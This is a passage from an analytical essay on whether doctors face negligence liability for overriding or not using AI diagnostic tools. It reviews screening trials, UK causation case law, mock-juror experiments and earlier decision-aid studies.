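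MASAI is strong evidence for using AI in a screening programme, but much weaker evidence against a radiologist who overrides one mark on one mammogram. The radiologists in the AI group made the final decisions, so the 80.5% already includes the effect of their overrides. The trial doesn't show whether they would have done better by overriding less.

Claimants' lawyers say a tool needs a large study behind it, along with support from clinical guidelines and authoritative bodies such as the royal colleges, before doctors can be negligent for not using it. In its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers called the example of the negligent radiologist potentially "overly simplistic" and wrote that failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent. Its caution is more persuasive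 because its members would benefit from a wider duty.

Other studies show why the accuracy of AI alone is a poor guide to what happens when people use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports these results alongside MASAI:

| Task and measure | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening: cancers caught | 73.8% | Not tested | 80.5% |
| Colonoscopy: patients in whom doctors found an adenoma | 40.4% | Not tested | 54.8% |
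| Written cases: median diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Mammograms: detection of cancers that the AI had missed | 71% | None, by selection | 39% |

The colonoscopy result comes from a randomised trial with 685 patients. Software that pointed out adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) during the examination helped doctors find more of them, mostly small ones.

The written cases come from a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors either the usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. Doctors with access to the model did little or no better than those without it, although the model working alone did much better than the doctors. The doctors who had the model may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked it poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.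 If the first explanation is right, they lost most of the benefit by overriding the model.

People and AI can do better together than either does alone. Berz cites a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues that used more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the doctors, and groups that combined people with AI did better still, because people and AI made different mistakes.

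The last row of the table comes from an experiment with ten NHS breast-screening readers and 60 mammograms. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers were much less likely to find it than when they worked unaided. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect in practice may be smaller. Still, it gives a radiologist a respectable reason to read the scan herself before looking at the tool's result, though not to ignore the tool altogether.

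### Proving what proper use would have changed

Although an overridden flag is on record, the patient in the head-scan lawsuit would still have to show that a careful second look or a repeat scan would have revealed the bleed in time, that the doctors would then have withheld t-PA, and that withholding it would have prevented or reduced the brain damage. The last point could be hard to show because the bleed was there before anyone gave the drug.

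If the radiologist never ran the tool, someone has to reconstruct its output. Mandagere reports the taskforce's view that expert evidence "obtained through experimentation" can sometimes fill such gaps. For a scan, this is fairly simple because an expert can run the tool on the stored images. The expert should use the version that the hospital could have used at the time, with the same settings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of a mammography tool gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening in Norway, compared with 87.1% for an older version.

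Both versions gave the highest score to only about 45% of interval cancers. If screening missed such a cancer, rerunning this tool on the woman's mammogram would have slightly less than an even chance of producing a top score. Even a top score might not have led to a diagnosis, because in MASAI it sent the mammogram to two radiologists, who could still have decided that it was normal.

A chatbot's advice would be harder to reconstruct, because nobody knows what the doctor would have asked and the same question may get different answers. An expert could describe the case to the same model many times, in different plausible wordings, and count how often it gave the right diagnosis. But the model may no longer be available by the time of the trial.

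A radiologist who left the tool off could also say that she would have dismissed its flag anyway, as she dismisses most of them. The doctor in Bolitho made a similar argument, that attending the boy would have made no difference. The court has to decide whether dismissing the flag would have been negligent. If a careful radiologist would have investigated it, the defendant's claim that she would have ignored it does not help her.

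If nobody can rerun the tool, the patient may have to rely on averages, and even good ones may not be enough. In MASAI, standard screening missed 26.2% of cancers, while screening with AI missed 19.5%. The risk of a miss was about a third higher without AI, well short of double. Assuming AI-supported screening found every cancer that standard screening would have, it would have caught only about a quarter of those that standard screening missed. A woman with a missed cancer could not show from these figures alone that AI would probably have made a difference, even if her clinic had been careless not to use it.

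Courts sometimes help claimants when the defendant's breach has left a gap in the evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments, so the court treated the employee's evidence generously and the employer's sceptically. A patient could argue by analogy that a radiologist who should have run a detector but did not is responsible for the missing output. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw the conclusion the claimant wanted from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. The patient would therefore first have to prove that the radiologist had a duty to run the detector.

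A more radical approach would be to apply the rule in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), an asbestos case in which it was enough to show that the defendant's breach had materially increased the risk of harm. Mandagere reports the taskforce's suggestion that courts might approach causation differently if AI's opacity made it scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened. Berz points out that the Supreme Court has since kept the Fairchild rule within narrow limits. A patient would struggle to claim that proof was impossible if the scan is still on file and the tool the hospital could have used still runs.

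## How mock jurors judge a professional who overrides AI advice

A radiologist who dismisses a correct AI flag may have had a good reason, such as a streak across the image caused by movement. If her case goes to trial in the United States, a lay jury will usually decide whether the reason was good enough. Since 2020, researchers have presented medical cases like this to more than 4,000 mock jurors. The jurors generally judged doctors more harshly for rejecting AI advice that turned out to be right. But how much more harshly varies a great deal, and small changes to the case can remove most of the difference.

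### A chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran the first of these experiments in March 2020. They took the story from Price and colleagues, who used a table of eight scenarios to predict when a doctor who receives AI advice will be liable. In the story, a woman has ovarian cancer, and her hospital routinely uses an approved system called Oncology-AI to recommend a dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommends either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard one of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient in every version.

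Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings favouring the doctor. Of the 2,060 people who finished the survey, the researchers excluded 693 who failed questions about the story and 11 for other reasons, such as taking the survey twice, leaving 1,356. Including everyone gave similar results.

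| AI recommends | Doctor | Doctor gives | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard dose | 5.77 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | Nonstandard dose | 5.09 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | Standard dose | 4.55 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Nonstandard dose | 3.87 |

Among doctors who gave the same treatment, those who followed the AI scored 1.22 points higher than those who overrode it. With the standard dose, the scores were 5.77 for following the AI and 4.55 for overriding it. With the nonstandard dose, they were 5.09 and 3.87. The doctor who accepted standard advice scored 1.90 points more than the one who rejected it, but that gap exaggerates the penalty for an override because the doctor who rejected the advice also gave five times the standard dose.

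In the same table, giving the standard dose raised the doctor's rating by 0.68 points, whether she had followed the AI or overridden it. Following the AI therefore mattered nearly twice as much to participants as giving the standard dose.

In Price and colleagues' table, a doctor who rejects unusual AI advice and gives standard care is safe from liability, while one who follows the AI away from standard care and harms the patient is probably liable. The participants ranked these two doctors the other way round, at 4.55 and 5.09 respectively. A real jury might never hear the first doctor's case, though, because a judge in a state that defers to medical custom can end the claim before trial if nobody can seriously dispute that she gave standard care.

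Tobia and colleagues checked whether the average ratings combined two groups of participants, one that thought only the AI's advice mattered and one that thought only standard care did. Two such groups would produce two clusters of ratings, one high and one low, whenever the AI recommended the unusual dose. The ratings formed a single cluster in every version, and 77% of participants rated both factors at or above the midpoint for importance.

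The researchers also asked whether most physicians would have made the same decision, which is close to the question under the custom rule. The answers showed the same pattern. The researchers predicted that as AI became more common, people would see following its advice as more normal, and the legal incentive to follow it would grow.

These ratings are not verdicts, and even the lowest, 3.87, is almost exactly in the middle of the scale. The average participant was therefore undecided about the doctor who overrode the AI and gave five times the usual dose.

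### The same case in America and Germany

Tacconelli and colleagues, including all three original researchers, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The four American averages were in the same order as before, but much closer together. The table compares doctors who gave the same dose.

| Participants | Standard dose: AI followed | Standard dose: AI overridden | Gap | Nonstandard dose: AI followed | Nonstandard dose: AI overridden | Gap |
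|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |

Among Americans, the penalty for overriding the AI fell by about two thirds between the two surveys, and the benefit of giving the standard dose fell from 0.68 to 0.29 points. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and seeing AI make mistakes may have left people less impressed by it, but that would not explain the second drop.

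The surveys differed in ways that could explain some of the fall. The replication used a different panel and a slightly different question. The researchers kept about 66% of the people who finished the 2020 survey, but only 52% of the Americans in the replication. If the new participants read the story less carefully, all the differences would shrink. Whatever the reason, the results don't support the prediction that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow.

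The German physicians, who stood in for court experts, rated overriding the AI half a point lower than following it, averaged over both doses. The gap was about the same among the American adults. The article prints the physicians' average rating for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale, but 6.07 fits the confidence intervals. Only 248 physicians were split across four versions, so the estimated gap for each dose is imprecise. For the standard dose, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.22-point advantage for overriding the AI to a 0.71-point penalty.

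German laypeople were the only group for whom giving the standard dose mattered more than following the AI. They rated a doctor about 0.3 points higher for giving the standard dose and 0.2 points higher for following the AI. So the penalty for an override is not the same everywhere, but a doctor can't assume that it disappears when other doctors are the judges.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people consider it equally reasonable to accept or reject nonstandard advice. They counted two averages as equivalent if a test showed that they differed by less than half a standard deviation, which is about 0.8 points for the Americans. No two of the four American averages are that far apart. The result rules out a large difference but not a small one.

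Mock jurors rate a doctor who rejects nonstandard AI advice lower for overriding the AI but higher for giving standard care. In 2020 these effects did not quite cancel out, and the doctor scored 0.54 points lower than one who accepted the advice. By 2023 the gap was 0.13 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is somewhat reassuring for doctors who have good reason to distrust an unusual recommendation.

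### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Bernstein and colleagues, who devised the mock head-scan lawsuit, studied how people judge a radiologist who fails to see something on a scan, rather than a doctor who chooses between treatments, as with a chemotherapy dose. Their study of 1,334 people was published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the design. Of the participants, 652 read about the missed brain bleed and 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, after which the patient died. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

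| What participants read about the AI | Sided with patient: brain bleed | Sided with patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% false discovery rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors' support for the radiologist was about 17 percentage points lower in the bleed case, and 13 or 14 lower in the cancer case, when the radiologist overrode a correct AI flag than when the story never mentioned AI. That comparison doesn't measure how people judge a radiologist who has a detector and leaves it off, because the story without AI had no detector.

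The radiologist benefited much less when the AI also missed the bleed than she suffered when it flagged the bleed. When the AI missed it, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient was only six percentage points lower than with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the cancer case, the share was less than two points lower. But a flag and a miss are both evidence of how hard an abnormality was to find, so if a flag counts as evidence that she should have seen the bleed, a miss by the same software should count as evidence that a careful radiologist might not have seen it.

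In the bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false cut the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the cancer case, the share fell only from 78.7% to 73.1%, which was not statistically significant. With roughly 130 people reading each version, only a gap of about 11 points or more would have been significant, so the study may have missed a smaller benefit to the radiologist. The researchers suggested that participants might have seen the two illnesses, or the severity of the two outcomes, differently, but did not test that explanation. A radiologist's lawyer would certainly want the jury to hear the error rate, but could not count on it to win the case.

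Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people often think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". If jurors assume that a flag is almost certainly right, ignoring it looks reckless, and learning the error rate corrects that assumption. This fits the 50% error rate for flags better than the 1% false omission rate, which hardly makes the AI look unreliable. Yet learning the 1% rate lowered the share of jurors siding with the patient in the bleed case from 50% to 34%. A simpler explanation is that jurors inferred the bleed was very hard to see, because the AI missed it despite being almost always right when it clears a scan.

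The participants who heard the 50% figure may not have reasoned better than those who didn't. Even a flag that is wrong half the time is a strong reason for a careful second look, especially when the treating doctor is about to give t-PA. But participants were no harsher on the radiologist who overrode such a flag than on one who had received no warning. A competent lawyer for the patient would argue that the flag called for a second look, but the participants heard no such argument.

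### One reading or two

The same team then compared two versions of the head-scan lawsuit in which the AI's flag was still correct. In one, the radiologist reads the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist reads it without AI, sees the flag, then reads it again, and finds no bleed either time. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants first learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists" in the circumstances.

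After one reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment. After two readings, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, close to the 56.3% when there was no AI in the story. The second reading seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although comparing separate experiments is a little risky.

Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for taking care over the scan, which is roughly what negligence law tells them to do. They did so even though the second reading didn't help the patient. The radiologist missed the same bleed twice, which someone could argue is worse than missing it once, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. This supports the view that professional judgement should protect a refusal, because it suggests that laypeople can distinguish a careful override from a careless one.

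However, the two versions differ in more than the number of readings, because the radiologist who read twice had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* includes this as a condition, with the penalty shrinking "at least if a radiologist gives an interpretation before AI is used". It would be useful to know which difference mattered to jurors. If they want a thorough second look, a department has to pay for the extra time, but if they want evidence of an independent opinion, a short note written before the AI's flag appears might be enough.

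Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice must weigh longer reading times against lower liability. An individual radiologist often can't make that choice, because her department decides how many scans she reads in a shift and whether the software shows its flag before or after her first reading. In this experiment, the order and number of readings changed the result by 22 points, more than the AI's correct flag had in the earlier experiment. If real jurors react similarly, a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit could depend heavily on a workflow her department designed, as defenders of institutional liability have argued.

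### Every case ends in harm

All of these stories end with an injured or dead patient because a negligence claim requires an injury, but that ending affects how people judge the decision that came before it.

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly. A juror with this bias might accept that a bleed was very hard to see and still think less of the radiologist because the patient suffered brain damage. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know what happened to believe they would have predicted it. A juror with this bias looks at the scan, already knowing where the bleed is, and thinks anyone would have spotted it.

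Baron and Hershey showed in 1988 that people judge the same medical decision more favourably after a success than after a failure. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a 2023 replication, found that the outcome shifted ratings of a physician's decision by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 in the original study. The bias appeared even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count. Telling jurors to ignore the outcome may therefore have little effect.

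Medical training doesn't remove the bias either. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch doctors who supervise trainee general practitioners marked the trainees' decisions in six ambiguous cases. The versions of each case differed only in the final sentence, which gave the outcome. The supervisors' marks averaged 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, on a scale where 5 or less meant insufficient performance.

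Professional accident investigators show a similar pattern. *Investigators are human too*, a 2025 study of healthcare incident investigations, found that people held staff more responsible when the outcome was worse, although they did not consider the worse incidents more avoidable. They rated nearly all the incidents as avoidable, with scores of about 4 out of 5, perhaps because of hindsight.

Very good care may offer some protection from harsher judgment after a bad outcome. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, 191 doctors, mostly emergency physicians, rated the care in four cases. A bad outcome lowered their ratings in three. They rated the fourth, a headache case written to show excellent care, about the same however it ended. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the experiment with two readings, where visible care made participants more forgiving of a terrible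 result.

Hindsight is a particular problem in radiology because the images can be re-examined later. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a study of old mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they did not know about the diagnosis and in 75% when they did. An expert witness in a malpractice case nearly always knows about the diagnosis.

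Brady quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once an abnormality is obvious enough for jurors to see, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. An AI flag could make defending the radiologist even harder, because it may mark the exact spot and it shows that software could detect the abnormality at the time. The patient can legitimately argue that the software detected it, but this argument is easy to overstate because what is easy for software to detect may be hard for a person to see.

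The patient suffered the same harm in all five versions of the bleed case, so outcome bias should have raised all five percentages. It can't by itself explain why participants were more likely to side with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed. It may help explain why more than half sided with the patient even without AI in the story, though missing a bleed does not in itself prove carelessness. A Wisconsin appeals court, in a passage Brady reproduces, held that a radiologist can follow every proper procedure and still miss an abnormality that is apparent in retrospect, without being negligent.

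Because every story involves harm, every override is a mistake. The AI was right whenever the chemotherapy doctor rejected its advice and wrong whenever she accepted it. The experiments therefore compare ignoring good advice with trusting bad advice. Tobia and colleagues were struck by how forgiving participants were of a doctor who trusted a bad recommendation, since other research has found that people lose confidence in algorithms after seeing them fail.

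The experiments never show mock jurors an override that turned out well, although 50 of the 65 overrides did at the invented hospital used earlier for Hand's formula. Real jurors seldom hear about such overrides either, but leaving them out means the experiments measure how people react to overrides that turn out badly, not whether they think doctors should be free to override AI.

### How far a mock verdict resembles a real one

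Participants in these studies read a short story and answer alone. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that real jurors would normally hear one expert in favour of taking the AI's advice and one against. They suggest that jurors might tend to believe the expert who supports the AI, but leave this for others to test.

The lack of expert witnesses matters more for the radiologist than for the chemotherapy doctor. In the head-scan story, participants learn nothing about her reasons except that she looked at the scan and concluded there was no bleed. At trial, her expert could show the jury a streak across the flagged area or an older scan with the same bright spot. Under Bolam and Bolitho, the English cases on professional opinion, her reasons could decide the outcome. The experiments are reasonable evidence of how jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI without explanation, but they provide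 very little evidence about a doctor who has documented her reasons.

Real jurors also deliberate, which could make the AI's effect larger. Suppose a court picks 12 people at random from a population whose opinions match those of the participants in the bleed case, and whichever side starts with a majority wins. The patient would start with a majority on about 56% of juries with no AI in the story, and on about 92% if the AI had flagged the bleed. That is a difference of 36 points between juries, compared with 17 points between individuals.

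Deliberation might just as easily shrink the gap. One juror who understands false alarms could persuade the other 11, and where verdicts must be unanimous, a stubborn minority has more power than it has in this calculation. A judge would also give jurors fuller legal instructions than a survey does.

Tobia and colleagues argue that jurors' attitudes matter even though most malpractice claims settle without reaching a jury. Settlements happen in "the shadow of the law", they say, because a hospital decides what to offer by guessing what a jury would do. Tacconelli and colleagues add that liability influences doctors through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers, even though doctors don't mechanically calculate their chances of being sued.

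These replies are fair about the direction of the effect but less convincing about its size. The penalty for an override fell by two thirds when the same researchers reran the same story, which makes it hard for an insurer to estimate how much an ignored flag adds to the value of a claim. Opinions about AI may also have changed since the most recent survey. Bernstein told Penn State that people's perceptions of AI, and their effect on human liability, are "evolving quickly along with the technology".

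The participants could also only find for or against the radiologist, not divide the blame between her, the hospital and the software company. Other research suggests that doctors would still receive much of the blame if jurors could divide it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a finding by Johns Hopkins researchers that people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

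But the list of parties people can blame does affect how they divide the blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 Americans stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user.

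None of those stories involved a professional overriding correct advice. People have less reason to blame an AI that was right. In the radiologist's case, the hospital is the more likely alternative target of blame. An experiment that let participants blame the hospital might find a smaller penalty for her, or it might find that they blamed the hospital as well without blaming her any less.

These studies estimate a doctor's chance of losing in court once a patient has been harmed. As Tobia and colleagues point out, her overall risk also depends on how often harm occurs. In the Stockholm comparison of bleed detectors, for example, the on-call radiologists missed 24 bleeds, and the best tool flagged 17 of them. Suppose every missed bleed led to a trial and courts decided these trials in line with the percentages in the bleed case.

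| How radiologists use the tool | Bleeds missed | Trials lost |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 24 | 13.5 |
| Ignore all 17 correct flags | 24 | 15.9 |
| Act on 4 of the 17, ignore 13 | 20 | 13.0 |

Radiologists who ignored all 17 correct flags would lose more trials than they would without the tool. But if they acted on just four of them, and the tool did not cause them to miss anything new, they would lose slightly fewer. People can therefore face a heavier penalty for each override and still have a lower overall risk of liability, provided they sometimes follow the tool's advice.

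Tobia and colleagues imagine a doctor who is extremely confident that the standard treatment an AI recommends will harm a particular patient. Accepting the advice would give her some protection in court, but they argue that a high enough chance of harm could and should outweigh that protection. If she is right, overriding the AI prevents the injury that the patient could have sued over.

### How much safer the AI was

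None of these experiments varied how much safer the AI was than the professional. This is a serious gap because the argument that declining a safer machine is careless depends on that difference. Participants in the chemotherapy experiment knew that Oncology-AI had regulatory approval, but an approved tool can still be worse than the doctor who uses it.

The error rates in the bleed case aren't enough to determine how good a tool is. If half of a tool's flags are false and 1% of the scans it clears show a bleed, its quality still depends on how common bleeds are.

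| Bleeds per 1,000 scans | Scans flagged | Bleeds found | Share of bleeds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 20 | about 10 | 51% |
| 200 | about 388 | about 194 | 97% |

A radiologist who found 85% of bleeds unaided would find far more of them than the tool in the first hospital and far fewer than the tool in the second, though the second tool would raise many false alarms. Participants who heard that half the flags were false could not have known which kind of tool she had overridden.

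This leaves two explanations for the penalty. People may believe that a doctor should generally defer to a more reliable machine, in which case they should blame her more for overriding an excellent tool than a poor one. Or they may be reacting only to her having ignored a correct warning. Jurors would then blame her just as much for overriding a poor tool that happened to be right once.

The 50% error rate helped the radiologist in the bleed case, which suggests that people care how reliable the AI is, but it made no clear difference in the cancer case. Researchers could easily test the effect of reliability directly by telling one group that the AI misses half as many bleeds as radiologists do and another that it misses twice as many, while keeping the rest of the story the same. If both groups blamed the radiologist equally, it would be hard to argue that jurors are punishing her for turning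 down the safer option.

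## Whether leaving a tool unused is blamed as much as overriding it

In the recent experiments on medical AI, the doctor either receives the AI's advice or has no AI at all. None of them describes a doctor who has a tool and doesn't use it, such as a radiologist who leaves a bleed detector off. In Tacconelli and colleagues' chemotherapy case, for example, the doctor consults Oncology-AI in every version. The evidence on non-use comes from earlier work on simpler decision aids, like scoring sheets and diagnostic programs.

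That work needs careful reading because "did not use an aid" can describe a doctor who had no aid to decline or one who had an aid and ignored it.

### Auditors who override a reliable aid

Investors may sue auditors for approving company accounts that turn out to be badly wrong. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave actual jurors a hypothetical lawsuit of this kind. In it, the auditor followed a decision aid, overrode it or did not use it, and the aid was either highly reliable or not.

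When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held the auditor more responsible for overriding it than for not using it. They held the auditor less responsible for following it, even though its recommendation turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, what the auditor did with it made almost no difference.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a better machine raises blame. Jurors barely blamed the auditor for overriding the unreliable aid, so they cared how good the advice usually was, and not just that the auditor had ignored it. That supports the view that declining a safer machine is careless, at least for overrides. But a reliable aid isn't necessarily more reliable than the auditor. The result also gives auditors an awkward incentive to avoid consulting good aids, because the better the aid, the more blame they risk by consulting it and then disagreeing.

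In *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, Rufus asked 226 qualified jurors to judge a lawsuit against a tax preparer. The preparer's use of a decision aid affected their judgements of liability whether or not the aid was reliable, and they were more lenient if the preparer had followed its recommendation.

Judges seem to react to decision aids too. *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes* (Jennings, Kneer and Reckers, 1993) found that 82 American judges relied on an audit firm's internal guidance when they assessed claims against the firm. *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures* (Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, 1995) reported that judges held a firm more liable for missing an error in a client's accounts if its auditors had used an aid incompletely than if they had used none. Using the aid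 fully did not reduce the firm's liability when the aid also missed the error.

Anderson and colleagues had expected judges to treat a firm's own aid as a sign of what a careful auditor does. If they are right, a hospital policy of running the bleed detector on every head scan would count against a radiologist who left it off. A hospital with no detector and no policy would have less to explain. That might influence its lawyers, though it is a poor reason not to buy a detector.

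### Doctors who defy an aid

Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, ran two experiments on how people judge doctors. In the first, 59 undergraduates read about a doctor who made a correct or an incorrect diagnosis, with or without an aid. The aid reduced the credit for a correct diagnosis and the criticism for a wrong one. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, add that the version with the aid described it as right more often than doctors, while the other version did not mention an aid.

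In the second experiment, 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read only about wrong diagnoses. The doctor either agreed with the aid, followed it against her own opinion, overrode it, or did not use one. Participants blamed her less when she agreed with the aid or followed it. They blamed her about as much for overriding the aid as for not using one. If real jurors reacted this way, consulting an aid could help a doctor in court but not hurt her.

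The medical students were less harsh than the undergraduates, but they predicted the undergraduates' answers accurately, which suggests that future doctors know how laypeople would judge them.

Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, used a much more realistic case. They filmed a malpractice trial about a patient with possible appendicitis and sent it on DVD to a national sample of adults eligible for jury service. Their conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), reports that they sent out 1,000 DVDs and received usable answers from 655 people.

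The aid was the Alvarado score, which adds up points for symptoms and test results. The patient's symptoms would have scored either a 7, which makes appendicitis probable, or a 4, which does not fit appendicitis. The trial had eight versions, which varied the symptoms, whether the physician used the score, and whether his decision about operating suited the symptoms. All eight ended in the same harm. Because jurors saw the same bad decisions with and without the score, the researchers could separate blame for a bad decision from any extra blame for defying an aid.

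The published paper reports that jurors were more likely to side with a physician whose decision suited the symptoms, and that using the aid did not affect the verdict. The conference abstract instead reports that jurors were significantly more likely to find that the physician had fallen below the standard of care if he had used the score and ignored a high result.

The abstract and the later paper could both be right, since an aid might make no difference on average and still hurt the physician in one version of the case. The researchers may also have changed their analysis before publication. The later paper deserves more weight, but its conclusion that using an aid does not affect the chance of losing may not hold for a surgeon who is about to ignore a high score. The version that hurt the physician in the abstract is also the one most like the head-scan lawsuit, because in both a tool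 warned of a dangerous condition and the doctor did not act on it.

The two accounts agree about punishment. The 249 jurors who found against the physician (38% of the total) rated how much punishment he deserved on a ten-point scale, and their ratings were harsher if he had defied the aid than if he had heeded it. This evidence is weaker than the verdicts because it rests on about 31 jurors per version, who were not a random selection, since each had already decided against the physician. Compensation is also supposed to depend on what the patient lost, not on the jury's anger.

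### An available aid that nobody consulted

*Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* (Pezzo, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on what happens when someone fails to consult a readily available aid. According to the paper, nobody had run such an experiment before.

In the first, participants read about a diagnosis by a physician or a car mechanic. Half learned that a computerised aid was available and that the physician or mechanic never consulted it. The other half read nothing about an aid. Not consulting the aid did not significantly affect how competent the physician seemed, whether the diagnosis turned out well or badly. The mechanic seemed more competent for not consulting it, but only when the diagnosis turned out badly. The reason is unclear, and the result may not mean much.

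The second experiment is closer to declining a safer machine, because participants saw figures showing that the aid was more accurate than the physician. Nurek and Kostopoulou describe how university students imagined being jurors in a malpractice trial over a misdiagnosis that had left the patient with life-changing complications. Some read that the physician had not consulted the aid because he did not trust it, and others that he had not consulted it because he believed he already knew what it would say.

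A physician who left the aid unused because he did not trust it received lower ratings than one who left it unused because he thought he knew its answer. Neither was rated lower than a physician in a story without an aid. Participants gave high ratings to a physician who consulted the aid and followed its incorrect suggestion, and low ratings to one who consulted it and ignored its correct suggestion.

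This is the best evidence that people blame non-use less than override, even when they know the machine is better, but it is not very strong. The participants were students, and a statistically non-significant result doesn't prove that failing to consult an aid makes no difference.

The students' view of the two reasons is also a little worrying for anyone who wants juries to protect good professional judgement. A radiologist can have excellent grounds for distrusting a bleed detector, such as a log of its false alarms. "I knew what it would say" is a much worse reason, because a tool is most useful when its result is unexpected. An English judge applying *Bolitho* might well reject that reason as illogical. But the physician in the story had no evidence for his distrust, and the students had just seen figures that contradicted it. They might have blamed him less if he had tested the aid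 and found that it performed poorly.

### Why the results conflict

The studies mostly agree that following an aid reduces blame. They disagree about whether overriding one is worse than never using it.

| Study | Who judged | Override, compared with no use | Following, compared with no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues, reliable aid | Jurors | More blame | Less blame |
| Lowe and colleagues, unreliable aid | Jurors | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |
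| Anderson and colleagues | Judges | More blame (for incomplete use) | No less blame |
| Pezzo and Pezzo | Students | About the same | Less blame |
| Arkes and colleagues, published verdicts | Mock jurors | No effect found | No effect found |
| Pezzo and colleagues | Students | Low ratings | Better ratings |

Reliability explains the difference between the first two rows, but probably not the rest. Pezzo and Pezzo described their aid as more accurate than doctors in their first experiment, so unreliability doesn't obviously explain why the doctor who defied the aid in the second experiment was blamed so little.

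A recorded warning may matter more, because a surgeon who ignores a score of 7 knows that this patient probably has appendicitis. In the stories about non-use, the doctor has no such warning to ignore. The reason for the decision may matter too, since changing one sentence about why the physician did not consult the aid changed the ratings he received.

If people who leave a tool off are blamed less because they received no warning, they may lose that advantage in a real trial. The patient's expert can run the bleed detector on the stored scan and show the jury a bright mark over the bleed. The radiologist would then look much more like one who had overridden a warning, although she never saw one. No experiment appears to have tested this, but it would be easy to do by telling half the participants what the unused tool would have found.

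### Newer studies of AI and the decision not to use it

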